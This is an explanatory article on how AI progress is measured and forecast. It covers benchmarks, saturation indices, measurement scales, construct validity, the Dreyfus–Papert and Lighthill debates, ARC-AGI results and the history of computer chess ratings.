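# Measuring long-range progress in AI, and whether it can predict future advances

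## What measuring progress in AI involves

Measuring progress in artificial intelligence (AI) means quantifying how the abilities of AI systems change over time, so that people can compare systems from different years. Companies and governments use these measurements when they choose systems or write rules for them. Forecasters also want to know whether past progress can predict when AI will reach a given level of ability.

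### The parts of a forecast

A forecast from past progress combines an indicator, which is a quantity that can be measured repeatedly, with the indicator's rate of change, a threshold value that represents the event being forecast, and the assumption that the rate will hold until the indicator reaches the threshold. Suppose the best AI system scored 40% on a test a year ago and scores 60% today, and a forecaster takes 90% as the mark of a competent professional. At 20 points a year, the remaining 30 points would take a year and a half. For a quantity that grows exponentially, the forecaster counts doublings instead. If the quantity doubles every seven months, growing eightfold takes three doublings, or 21 months.

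Calculating a forecast date is easy, but getting suitable data is hard. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) sets out the conditions for a meaningful forecast. Observers must be able to check whether the target has been reached, the observations must be comparable, and the margin of error must allow for changes in the test itself. Predicting ability from another quantity, such as computation, also requires data on both for the same systems. Only seven of the 62 systems in Costa's sample had both an estimate of training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model) and a time horizon (a measure of the length of task a system can complete) from the testing organisation METR. Most companies with closed models do not disclose their training compute, and none of the open models in the sample had a time horizon. Costa chose the sample himself and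 does not present it as a census. Forecasters can plot scores over time without compute figures, but those who also want to explain the trend have very little data to use.

Forecasters usually set thresholds by human performance, so they have to specify which humans, with what tools and how much time. Costa asks for these details because a single old score from a handful of people is a poor measure of what humans can do. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), human comparisons also don't help distinguish between systems that are all better than people, which makes forecasts less certain.

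The assumption that the rate will hold, unlike the others, concerns the future, so even careful analysis of past data cannot settle it. In the *International AI Safety Report* (2026), Bengio, Clare and colleagues judged that progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow or stop for lack of data or energy, continue at current rates, or speed up dramatically because AI systems begin to help with AI research.

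### Inputs, test scores and effects

People who follow AI track what goes into the systems, how the systems score on tests, and how they affect the world. Someone judging a school could similarly look at its budget, its exam results, or what its pupils go on to do. Allan Dafoe, who studies AI governance, made this distinction for AI in slides published by the Future of Life Institute (2019), which listed "inputs, capabilities, performance" as things to measure.

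Inputs to AI progress include computation, money and methods. The research organisation Epoch AI keeps running records of computation, hardware efficiency, power consumption and training costs. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites these as existing indicators and calls for others that go beyond them. Methods are harder to quantify than money. Researchers usually express algorithmic progress as how much less computation a newer method needs to reach the same performance.

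Effects on the world include adoption, productivity and employment. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week. In some countries more than half of the population used AI, while across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share was probably below 10%. Adoption depends on price and internet access as well as on what the technology can do. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) focus more narrowly on how much AI research is now done by AI systems. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, they warn that test scores may not reflect real automation and propose other measures, including the share of research spending that goes to capital.

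Most arguments about progress in AI are about test scores, which measure ability more directly than inputs such as spending do, and appear sooner than effects such as changes in employment. A forecaster needs separate evidence to draw conclusions about one kind of indicator from another, but can easily skip that step, for instance by concluding that ability has grown tenfold because spending has, or by treating a high exam score as proof that a profession is about to change.

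### Benchmarks and saturation

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. A driving test works in a similar way. The candidate performs set manoeuvres, the examiner counts the faults, and the result represents the broader ability to drive safely. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent a phenomenon. In GSM8K, a well-known benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning. The task is to answer grade-school mathematics word problems, and the metric is whether the answer exactly matches the correct one.

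Costa describes a system's test score as a function of its underlying ability, the version of the test, the instructions and tools the testers supply, the computation they allow during the test, how they judge the answers, and an error term. Two scores from different years can therefore differ because the testers changed the conditions, even if the systems are equally able, and someone who plots them on one line will mistake that change for progress.

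Benchmarks also become less useful as systems improve. If newspaper editors took a spelling test meant for eight-year-olds, nearly all of them would score 19 or 20 out of 20, so the test could not show who spells best or whether next year's editors are better. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the best systems' scores are so close that chance could explain the differences, and are also near the highest that the test allows in practice. If the scores are close together but well below that maximum, the paper calls this stagnation, which a new method may end.

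To see how common saturation is, they compared the best and the fifth-best score on each of 60 language benchmarks. Their index is

S = exp(−R²),

where R is the gap between the two scores divided by the standard error of that gap. S is near 1 when the gap is small compared with chance variation, and near 0 when it is large. By this index 29 of the 60 benchmarks showed high or very high saturation.

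That count depends heavily on how the index adjusts for test size. The researchers did not want very large tests to dominate the results, so by default they replaced the number of questions with its square root. A test of 10,000 questions on which the best system scores 92% and the fifth-best 90% is therefore treated as a test of 100 questions, and gets an index of about 0.78, which counts as high. With all 10,000 questions, the index would be practically zero. When the researchers removed this adjustment for all 60 benchmarks, their order hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18.3% of them stayed in the same band. The index also takes the best score so far as the ceiling, so it cannot by itself distinguish saturation from stagnation.

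A saturated benchmark has no room left to show improvement, so a curve that flattens near the top is not evidence that AI has stopped improving. Saturation on a good test may show that the systems have mastered the skill, but saturation alone does not prove it. In either case, someone has to write a harder test to measure further progress, so a record covering several decades has to use many different tests. Some researchers combine them statistically, as Epoch AI does in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives each model a single score computed from many benchmarks.

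### Scales

Whether progress has a meaningful rate depends on the type of scale used to measure it. The usual classification of scales comes from the psychologist S. S. Stevens, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* illustrates it with physical examples. An ordinal scale gives only order. The Mohs scale, for example, ranks minerals by hardness from 1 to 10, but the difference in hardness between 3 and 4 need not equal the difference between 8 and 9. On an interval scale, a unit is the same amount everywhere. A difference of ten degrees Celsius is the same at any temperature, but 60 degrees is not twice as hot as 30 because the scale's zero is arbitrary. A ratio scale, such as kelvins or kilograms, also has a true zero, so it makes sense to say that one quantity is twice another.

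Stevens distinguished types of scale by which changes to the numbers preserve their information. On an interval scale, every number can be multiplied by a positive constant and have another constant added, as when converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. On an ordinal scale, the numbers can be changed in any way that keeps their order. Such changes can alter the relative sizes of the gaps between numbers. A claim that progress is speeding up or slowing down compares those gaps, so it needs at least an interval scale.

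The share of correct answers on a test meets this requirement as a count of correct answers, but it may not as a measure of the ability behind them. Psychologists have met the same difficulty in testing people. According to Open Measure's *Basic Empirical Operations*, intelligence tests use ordinal scales intended to approximate interval ones.

Suppose three successive models take the same test and score 20%, 50% and 80%. We can measure the improvement from each model to the next in percentage points, or by how many times the error rate halves. The number of halvings is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the old error rate to the new one.

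| Model | Score | Error rate | Gain in percentage points | Halvings of the error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 80% | – | – |
| B | 50% | 50% | 30 | 0.68 |
| C | 80% | 20% | 30 | 1.32 |

Progress from A to B to C is steady when measured in percentage points. It speeds up when measured in halvings of the error rate, with the second step almost twice the size of the first. It slows down when measured in doublings of the success rate, from 1.32 doublings in the first step to 0.68 in the second. C is better than B, and B is better than A, on all three measures.

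This choice also affects the forecast. If each new model adds 30 points, the next one will pass a threshold of 99%, though its predicted score of 110% is impossible. If the latest rate of 1.32 halvings per model holds instead, the error rate will fall from 20% to 8%, then to 3.2%, 1.3% and 0.5%, so the fourth model from now will be the first to pass. With one model a year, the same three scores can therefore put the threshold either one year away or four.

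The right measure depends on what the user wants. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, imagine two software engineers with AI coding tools. One checks the work every few hours and wants it to be correct as often as possible. Her measure stops at 100%, so she notices less and less difference between tools as they improve. The other wants a tool that can finish the longest possible task with a tolerable number of errors, and his measure has no ceiling. Fogelson and colleagues add that developers often choose a metric because it ranks models correctly, without requiring the size of the gaps between models to be meaningful. They also estimate that when errors are already rare, each halving of the error rate takes roughly 90 times as much training compute. The derivation assumes that the steps of an answer are independent, which is an idealisation, but it shows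 how steady growth in compute could keep halving the error rate at a steady pace while the percentage score flattens.

Real scores behave the same way. Costa compared six systems on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and on its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. In percentages, a 10-point gap on MMLU corresponded to a gap of about 13 points on MMLU-Pro. When he converted the scores to log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, the gaps almost matched. Six systems are too few to settle the relation, and MMLU-Pro also has different questions. Still, the two tests seemed to use the same unit when he expressed the scores as log-odds, but not when he used percentages.

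### Construct validity

Equal units would not help if the test measured the wrong thing. Lawyers must pass a bar exam, but they don't spend their days answering exam questions, as the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor remark in a passage quoted in *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (2025). A system that passes the exam may therefore not be able to do a lawyer's work. Construct validity is how far a test measures the ability it is taken to measure. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers needed it for traits, such as personality, that no one can observe directly. The abilities that AI benchmarks are used to measure can't be observed directly either. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) says that the public cares whether a system can do mathematics, not how it does on one benchmark.

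A test can fail to measure what it should for mundane reasons. Bean and colleagues cite AIME, a mathematics competition that forbids calculators. Its writers choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a benchmark that reuses the questions will not predict how well a system handles larger numbers, which language models struggle with. The researchers reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that 53.4% of the articles presented some evidence of construct validity. Of the articles that defined what they were measuring, nearly half used a contested definition.

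*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) concludes that many benchmarks are largely useless. Bean and colleagues' review doesn't support a claim that strong, because they counted what articles reported, and a test that nobody has checked may still be sound. The natural way to check a new test is to see whether its results agree with those of older tests of the same ability and differ from those of tests of other abilities. But according to *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), few if any of the older tests have been checked this way themselves, so agreement with one of them proves little. The paper instead compares whole groups of benchmarks, using 56 benchmarks and 53 models.

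A test that measures ability imperfectly can still show the right rate of progress if its error stays constant, just as a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high still gives the right rate of warming. An error that changes over time is more harmful to forecasting because it distorts the trend. For example, if developers tune their systems to a familiar test, scores rise faster than ability, and a forecaster will overestimate the rate of progress even if every score is recorded correctly.

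### Three views of the record

People draw three different conclusions from this record. Some think AI has made little progress toward intelligence, whatever its systems score on particular tasks. Others think AI has improved steadily for decades and that the trend is a reasonable guide to what comes next. A third group thinks one can rank AI systems from worse to better but cannot measure how much they have improved, because no interval scale of AI capability exists.

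People who hold these views disagree about how far researchers have come towards human-level AI, and about whether the main measures, combined test scores and the length of tasks AI can complete, are sound. They also disagree about whether gains on tests carry over to real work and whether past rates of progress will continue. Forecasters have long extrapolated trends in AI, and many of the dates they predicted have passed, so their record provides independent evidence on some of these questions.

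## The case that AI has made little progress toward intelligence

People who think AI has made little progress toward intelligence usually accept that AI systems can do more than they used to. They deny that this brings researchers closer to general intelligence, because the methods that work on today's tasks may never work on the rest. If they are right, researchers could measure a trend in test scores accurately and still be unable to use it to predict when AI will reach human level.

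### Dreyfus and the first-step fallacy

The best-known version of this view is *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a paper the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus wrote for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Dreyfus (1965) reviewed work on games, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition, and in most of it he found an early success followed by a long stall. Researchers had a working mechanical dictionary by 1954, and five government agencies spent about $16 million on machine translation over the next ten years, but no program could reliably use context to choose the right word. In chess, a program at Los Alamos beat a beginner on a six-by-six board. Dreyfus wrote that the only improvement nine years later was that machines played badly on a full-sized board. He judged progress against researchers' own forecasts, such as Herbert Simon's prediction in 1957 that a computer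 would be world chess champion within ten years.

A well-known collection of AI papers had defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". Dreyfus replied that by this definition the first man to climb a tree could claim progress toward the moon. The climber is a few metres closer, but no tree is tall enough, and getting better at climbing won't help him. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel had noticed the same thing in his own field, machine translation. Researchers had solved many problems quickly, but these were the simplest, and the few that remained were very hard. Bar-Hillel used the term "first-step fallacy" for the mistake of treating a limited early success as evidence that the last step will succeed too, and Dreyfus later adopted the term.

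Dreyfus restated his reasons in a letter to The New York Review of Books in 1974. Taken together, the paper and the letter give roughly this argument:

1. Programs succeed at tasks for which a programmer can state all the relevant facts in advance. In checkers, only the colour and position of the pieces matter.
2. Ordinary intelligent behaviour depends on context. People pick out what is relevant from everything they know, and nobody can list those facts beforehand.
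3. Success at tasks with a fixed list of facts is evidence of progress toward ordinary intelligence only if the same methods, taken further, will also handle context.
4. The methods have stalled wherever context matters, which suggests that they will not.
5. The successes are therefore not evidence that researchers are on the way to intelligence.

The letter illustrates the problem of context with the sentence "The book is in the pen." Readers who know the usual sizes of books and pens will think of a playpen. But in a James Bond film, the pen might well be a fountain pen, so even facts about size matter only in some situations. Dreyfus thought that chess players also rely on context. They first notice that some part of the board looks promising, which programs could not do, and only then work through the possible moves one by one, as programs could.

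He concluded from this that digital computers could handle simple associations, such as looking up words in a dictionary, and simple formal problems, such as noughts and crosses. They could handle complex formal problems, such as chess, only to a small extent, and everyday language not at all. Significant progress in chess and language, he argued, would need a different sort of computer, and the human brain was the only known example.

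The third step is sound as a point about evidence. An observation supports a hypothesis only if it is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that current methods can lead to general intelligence, which is odds of 1 to 4. If a new success would be equally likely on the right path and on a dead-end path, the probability stays at 20%. If it would be five times as likely on the right path, the odds rise to 5 to 4, and the probability to about 56%. The argument therefore depends on whether dead-end methods could have produced the successes so far. Dreyfus took the stagnation he saw in the field as evidence that they could.

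### Papert's reply

Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at MIT, disputed that evidence in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (Papert, 1968), objecting that Dreyfus never said how he measured progress or how much of it would refute him. Dreyfus had also relied on the earliest programs, most of them from a single anthology published in 1963, so his evidence could hardly reflect later work. Papert arranged for him to play a newer chess program by Richard Greenblatt at MIT, and Dreyfus lost badly. When a newsletter printed the game beside his remark that no chess program could play even amateur chess, Dreyfus protested that he had been describing the state of the field, not predicting its future.

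Papert thought the game put Dreyfus in a dilemma. If Dreyfus said that Greenblatt's program was not a significant development because it was not a world champion, then the boundary he called "near" would lie beyond the ability of most human players, and AI researchers could hope for a great deal. If he admitted that the program was significant, then his way of locating the boundary had failed its first test.

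According to Papert, Dreyfus also ignored quantities. He judged all digital computers by the small machines of the first decade and never asked whether a computer with a thousand or a million times the capacity would do better. Papert himself expected that a truly intelligent system would have to be large, with far more knowledge than one programmer could supply. On that view, the failure of small experiments shows very little. Later progress supports this part of the reply, since the frontier models of the 2020s owe much of their ability to enormous amounts of computation and data. Their success doesn't show that size is enough, and Papert did not claim that it was.

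### The Lighthill report

James Lighthill, an applied mathematician at Cambridge, reached a similar verdict after spending two months reading and talking to researchers. Britain's Science Research Council was receiving more and more applications for AI funding and wanted an outsider's opinion. The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) contains his survey and comments by people who knew the field.

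Lighthill sorted AI research into three categories by its long-term aim. Category A, advanced automation, covered machines that replace people for a particular purpose, such as reading printed characters. Category C covered computer models of the brain and nervous system. Category B, which he called both "building robots" and a bridge between the other two, covered devices that mimic human abilities without doing useful work. He thought they were justified mainly by what they contributed to A and C. He found "rather respectable progress" in A and C, though less than researchers had expected, and more serious disappointment in B. The disappointment in B counted against the whole field, because in his view only B made AI a single subject.

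Dreyfus's letter quotes Lighthill's verdict that the work was encouraging where programs dealt with highly specialised problems and used a lot of human knowledge about them, but "wholly discouraging" where they were meant to solve problems in general. The encyclopedia article *Lighthill report* adds that he expected category A to become ordinary engineering within 25 years, category C to join psychology and neurobiology, and researchers to give up category B. British universities and funding bodies lost confidence in AI for almost a decade after the report.

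He blamed many of the failures on the combinatorial explosion, the rapid growth in the number of possibilities as a problem gets bigger. Papert's figures for board games assume about 30 legal moves in a chess position and about 7 in a checkers position, so a program that looks *n* moves ahead faces 30ⁿ sequences in chess and 7ⁿ in checkers. For six moves, that is 729 million sequences in chess and about 118,000 in checkers. Faster machines help little. Looking two more moves ahead in chess multiplies the work by 900, so a computer a thousand times as fast can look only about two moves further ahead.

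John McCarthy, who named artificial intelligence, answered that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the start. He wrote in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that "heuristic" in AI usually means a device for reducing it. Dreyfus saw the same weakness in Lighthill's case, since if the number of combinations was the only obstacle, someone could always reply that better heuristics were coming.

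McCarthy objected mainly to Lighthill's three categories, which left out what McCarthy considered the main work of AI. This was to study how information is structured and how problems can be solved, whether by an animal, a person or a machine. Lighthill did not recognise this aim, so he could not find progress toward it. Still, McCarthy conceded that AI had been "only moderately successful", and he complained of papers that report a computer doing something new without explaining how the program works. Dreyfus would have agreed that such a result alone is little evidence of intelligence.

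In 1997 the IBM computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, mainly by examining enormous numbers of positions. Dreyfus had been wrong to think this would need a different kind of machine from a digital computer, and McCarthy had been wrong to expect that even master-level play would require programs to recognise general patterns on the board. But Deep Blue could do nothing except play chess, so its victory was poor evidence of progress toward general intelligence.

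### Chollet's definition of intelligence

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, based a definition of intelligence on this worry in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argued that skill at a task reveals little about intelligence, because developers can raise a system's skill as far as they like by building in knowledge of the task or training on more examples. A student who has seen the exam paper beforehand can likewise get full marks without understanding the subject.

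Chollet therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. For each task his formula contains the ratio

generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience),

which it averages over a range of tasks, with weights. Generalisation difficulty is how far the task goes beyond what the system has already met. Priors are the relevant knowledge that the system starts with, and experience is the relevant information it receives while learning. Suppose two systems reach the same level on equally unfamiliar tasks, and each began with 1 unit of built-in knowledge. If one needed 1 unit of experience and the other 99, the denominators are 2 and 100, so the faster learner is 50 times as intelligent by this measure.

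Nobody can calculate these quantities for a real system, because Chollet defined them through the length of the shortest program that produces a given result. Mathematicians have proved that no general procedure can find that length. Chollet needed a test that kept priors and experience low for everyone, so that the score would depend mostly on generalisation.

### How an ARC task works

His test was the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured input and output grids that all follow the same unstated rule. The test-taker must then produce the output for a new input. For example, the input in each of three pairs might contain several shapes, and the output only the largest of them. A person sees the rule at once and can apply it to a fourth grid, even if its shapes and colours are new.

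Several features of ARC make it hard to score well just by training on more data. The tasks follow different rules, so learning the rule for one does not solve the next. Chollet kept 200 of the original 1,000 tasks secret so that developers could not train on them. The tasks require no language or school knowledge, only simple counting and geometry and ideas that people acquire very early in life, such as that objects persist. Guessing is also very unlikely to work, because every square must be right and even a three-by-three output in ten colours has a billion possible colourings.

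ARC was thus meant to be a test that dead-end methods would fail. Its weakness is that developers can train a system for this type of puzzle without seeing the secret tasks, because they can use the public tasks and generate any number of similar ones. A system trained on millions of grid puzzles has a lot of experience in Chollet's sense, but its score doesn't reflect that experience.

### What happened to the ARC scores

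For some years ARC-AGI-1 seemed to confirm the critics' view. The winner of an open competition in 2020 solved only about 20% of the hidden tasks, and much larger language models brought little improvement. But in December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% within the test's cost limit, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. In *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), Chollet accepted the result as a real advance in adapting to new tasks, though OpenAI had trained the model on 75% of the public training tasks. He did not consider o3 artificial general intelligence (AGI), because it still failed some very easy tasks.

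The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, has since released two harder versions. ARC-AGI-2 keeps the grid puzzles but makes the rules more complicated. ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small interactive games that come without instructions, so the system has to work out the goal and what its moves do by playing. The score measures efficiency as well as success, because it depends on how many actions the system needs compared with people.

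| Test | Date | Score | Model or source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2020 | about 20% | Competition winner, hidden tasks |
| ARC-AGI-1 | July 2026 | 97.5% | Claude Opus 5, verified by ARC Prize |
| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | 3.0% | Early result |
| ARC-AGI-2 | September 2026 | 95.0% | OpenAI's own table |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.5% | Claude Opus 4.6, best frontier model at release |
| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | 30.2% | Claude Opus 5, verified by ARC Prize |
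| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | 62.7% | GPT-6 Astra, standard set-up |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | 99.9% | GPT-6 Astra, set-up with OpenAI's features |

The last two rows describe the same model on the same day. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation uses the 62.7% score for comparisons with other companies' models, because it comes from software that treats all models alike. The 99.9% score comes from a set-up with added features, which OpenAI designed to manage what information the model keeps available during a long game. Chollet's definition doesn't settle which figure is better. If the added features would help with any long task, they are arguably part of the system's general ability. If they suit these games in particular, they are built-in knowledge, and some of the skill comes from OpenAI's design rather than the system's general ability.

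Scores fell almost to zero with each new version of the test. A critic can argue that if the systems had acquired a general ability to learn, they should have kept some of it when the format changed. But the designers of a new version look for tasks that current systems fail, so a low starting score is partly a result of the design. It shows that some tasks are still easy for people and hard for AI, but is little evidence of how many such tasks there are.

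A defender of steady progress will point to the speed of the recovery. It took about five years from the release of ARC-AGI-1 to o3's result. The best score on ARC-AGI-2 reached 95% about 18 months after its release, and on ARC-AGI-3 the best score on the standard set-up passed 60% in under six months. But ARC became famous in the meantime, which gave developers more reason to prepare for it, so the scores alone cannot distinguish faster learning from more preparation.

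Even so, the results count against the critics' simplest argument, that AI systems only reproduce what they have memorised. Memory alone would not solve hidden tasks with new rules, or games whose goals the player has to discover. Success on these is more likely if the methods generalise at least to some extent than if they don't generalise at all. How much more likely depends on how much related practice the systems had, which AI companies rarely publish. The results are also weaker evidence of how AI would perform beyond small grids, in settings where a task can last for months and nobody supplies a score. So far, AI has had weaker results in real work than on tests.

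### What the critics say now

OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra saturates ARC-AGI-3, but the ARC Prize Foundation does not claim that the model is AGI. This is consistent with Chollet's earlier report on o3, in which he wrote that AGI will have arrived when people can no longer invent tasks that are easy for ordinary humans but hard for AI. By that standard, a high score on any one version of the benchmark is progress, but researchers could conclude that they had reached AGI only after failing for a long time to devise a new version.

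The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus used an image much like Dreyfus's in *Is "Deep Learning" a Revolution in Artificial Intelligence?* (2012), describing the new neural networks as a better ladder that would not necessarily reach the moon. Since then he has mainly complained that such systems are unreliable in situations that differ from their training data. In September 2026 the Spanish newspaper Expansión reported, in *AGI has arrived*, that Marcus disputed the description of GPT-6 Astra as AGI.

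Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, objects to large language models in particular. In 2023 he called them an off-ramp on the highway to human-level AI, and the French outlet Alliancy reported in *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026) that he still considers them "not a viable path". LeCun believes that an intelligent system needs an internal model of the world to predict the results of its actions and make plans. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he asked how a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours of practice. His question is close to Chollet's idea of efficiency, but a learner meets far more variety in the physical world than on a grid. ARC-AGI-3 requires a player to work out the effects of its actions, so the recent scores are some evidence against LeCun's position. He can reply that a small artificial game is much easier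 to model than a street.

### Whether results could refute the argument

No test result can refute the first-step argument as a general rule, because the rule only describes when a success counts as evidence. It would apply just as well to a system one step short of human-level AI. In 1968, Papert agreed that a program that does one thing well is not intelligent, but warned that a critic can go on asking for one more proof forever. The critic can object that a chess program hasn't learned to play, or, if it has, that it learned under artificial conditions. A similar habit prompts the common complaint that people stop calling a task AI once a computer can do it.

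A critic who says where current methods will fail makes a claim that results can refute. Dreyfus made such claims, though he denied offering a proof of impossibility. The philosopher Bernard Williams, who had reviewed Dreyfus's *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), accepted this correction in his reply in *The New York Review of Books*, but found it very unclear how much Dreyfus was trying to show. The computer scientist Anthony Oettinger had treated the dispute as empirical, writing in his preface to the book that new evidence might some day corroborate or destroy either position.

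The evidence has gone against Dreyfus on his most definite claim. In a 1974 letter, he said that optimists had to show how a computer could either ignore human context or have it programmed in. He gave children's stories as an example of what computers could not understand, because the stories involve owning, giving and wanting. Language models now answer questions about such stories and translate everyday prose. This is progress by his 1974 standard, and it happened on digital computers, which he had ruled out in 1965.

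His criticism of the methods of his day has held up better. These models are neural networks, which adjust themselves to huge numbers of examples. Nobody wrote down the facts of human life for them as explicit rules. An essay by Dreyfus and his brother Stuart presents neural networks and rule-based programs as rival schools, one built on statistics and the other on logic. In 1965 Dreyfus quoted the mathematician Claude Shannon, who wondered whether someone could design a computer that works naturally with patterns and "vague similarities". Neural networks fit that description fairly well, although they run as software on ordinary digital hardware. So Dreyfus was largely right that explicit rules would not enable computers to use everyday language, but wrong to conclude that digital computers could not use it.

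The current critics have also said what would change their minds. LeCun would be wrong about the path to intelligence if a system built mainly on a language model learned physical skills as quickly as people do. In *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider about AGI* (2022), Marcus offered Musk a bet on five tasks he thought AI would not master by 2029. They included understanding a film or a novel well enough to answer questions about it, cooking competently in an unfamiliar kitchen, and writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in plain language. Language models have come much closer to some of these than to others. Cooking still looks the hardest, because it needs a robot that can handle objects it has never seen.

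## The case that AI has improved steadily for decades

People who think AI has improved steadily answer the critics with long series of measurements. Dreyfus and Lighthill compared programs with human intelligence, or with what researchers had promised, and concluded that the field had stalled. But on single tasks measured the same way each year, machines often kept improving, even when funding bodies had lost interest in AI. The longest good series comes from computer chess.

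### The Elo scale

Chess organisations rate players on a scale named after the physicist Arpad Elo. A difference in rating predicts what share of the points the stronger player will win, with one point for a win and half a point for a draw. Regan, in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, gives the usual version of the formula, which amounts to

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

where d is the player's rating minus the opponent's, and E is the expected share of the points. For a lead of 200 points, 10^(−0.5) is about 0.316, so E is 1/1.316, or 76%. Such a player should score 7.6 points in ten games.

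Players who do better than the formula predicts gain rating points, and those who do worse lose them. The change is the difference between the actual and expected scores, multiplied by a constant that the organisation chooses. If the constant is 20 and our player scores 9 points instead of the expected 7.6, the rating goes up by 28.

In the Elo rating system, a 200-point lead means the same expected score between two beginners as between two grandmasters, and every 400 points of lead multiplies the stronger player's odds by ten. Percentage scores on a test don't work this way. Elo's zero point is arbitrary, though, as on the Celsius scale.

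### Chess ratings since the 1960s

Richard Greenblatt's program, which beat Dreyfus, entered its first tournament in 1967, where it drew one game and lost four. In 1968 the chess master David Levy bet that no computer would beat him in a match within ten years, and he won the bet. After that, programs beat increasingly strong human players.

| Year | Program | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| late 1960s | Greenblatt's program | roughly 1,400 |
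| about 1980 | Best programs | about 2,000 |
| early 1980s | Belle and Cray Blitz | above 2,200 (master) |
| 1988 | HiTech | above 2,400 |
| about 1989 | Deep Thought | 2,552 (grandmaster) |
| 1997 | Deep Blue | 2,700–2,900 (estimates) |
| 2006 | Rybka 1.2 | 2,902 |
| 2008 | Deep Rybka 3 | 3,238 |
| 2020 | Stockfish 12 | 3,573 |

The ratings up to 1997 come mostly from games against people. Deep Blue played too few games for a reliable rating. The later figures come from the Swedish Chess Computer Association, which played programs against one another from 1984 to 2023 and used games against humans to calibrate its list in 2000. Magnus Carlsen's 2,882 is the highest rating any human has reached. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) puts the best program of 2021 at 3,547, which is 665 points higher. Elo's formula gives Carlsen at his peak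 an expected score of about two points in a hundred games against it.

Estimates of the average gain depend on the period. Thompson and colleagues found 37.6 points a year from 1957 to 2019. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) found about 50 a year over four decades, and the leader of the Swedish list gained 54 a year between 1984 and 2020. AI's reputation had little effect on the rate of improvement. The market for specialised AI computers collapsed in 1987 and a second period of disappointment followed, but the top rating on the Swedish list rose from 1,923 at the end of 1987 to 2,235 at the end of 1993. That is 52 points a year, almost exactly the long-run average.

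AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* looked for sudden jumps in the Swedish Chess Computer Association's rating list up to 2018 and found none equal to ten years of ordinary progress. The biggest, worth about four years, came in 2008, when the top rating rose by 303 points. The association had switched to faster computers at the same time as it added Deep Rybka 3 to the list. According to Grace, the average program gained 120 points then, which leaves roughly 180 for Rybka's better play. Two other rating lists also jumped when Rybka appeared, though their hardware had not changed.

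### How chess programs got better

Chess programs faced the combinatorial explosion that Lighthill had blamed for the failures of AI, but each extra level of search made a program stronger by a roughly constant amount. In the 1970s Ken Thompson played versions of his program Belle against each other and found that each extra level added around 200 Elo points, for ratings between 1,400 and 2,000. Computing power grew exponentially, so programs could add levels, and gain rating points, at a steady rate. Neil Thompson and colleagues estimate that ten times the computing power brought 242 points. The computing power that chess programs used grew by 38% a year, which by itself would give about 34 points a year.

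Programmers also found ways to examine fewer positions. With a method called alpha-beta pruning, a program stops examining a move as soon as it finds a reply that makes the move worse than one it has already considered. Regan writes that this reduces the growth in positions to about a factor of six per level, and that later shortcuts, which search unpromising moves less deeply, bring it below two. Without pruning, the number of positions grows 35-fold with each level, so a program that can examine a billion positions can look about 6 levels ahead. With a factor of six it can look between 11 and 12 levels ahead, and with a factor of two about 30. The later shortcuts sometimes cause a program to overlook a good move that it judged unpromising, but on balance they have made programs much stronger.

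It is harder to say how much of the gain came from hardware. In Thompson and colleagues' data, computing power explains 88% of the variation in strength, while Grace attributes about half of the progress to hardware. The 88% probably overstates hardware's share. Programs improved over the same years as computers, so the correlation with computing power also reflects the effect of better programs. Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that their figure implicitly includes the algorithm changes needed to use more computing power. They also measure computing power in chess positions per second, which a programmer can raise by writing more efficient code.

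Running a new program on old hardware is more informative. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, an experiment from 2021, simulated this for Stockfish 8, a program from 2016. It matched the program against a copy of itself with half the thinking time, kept halving the time, and added up the rating losses over twelve halvings. On the home computers of 1997, Stockfish 8 would have played at about the level of Garry Kasparov, the world champion who lost to the supercomputer Deep Blue that year. Home computers running the programs of their day didn't reach that level until about 2006.

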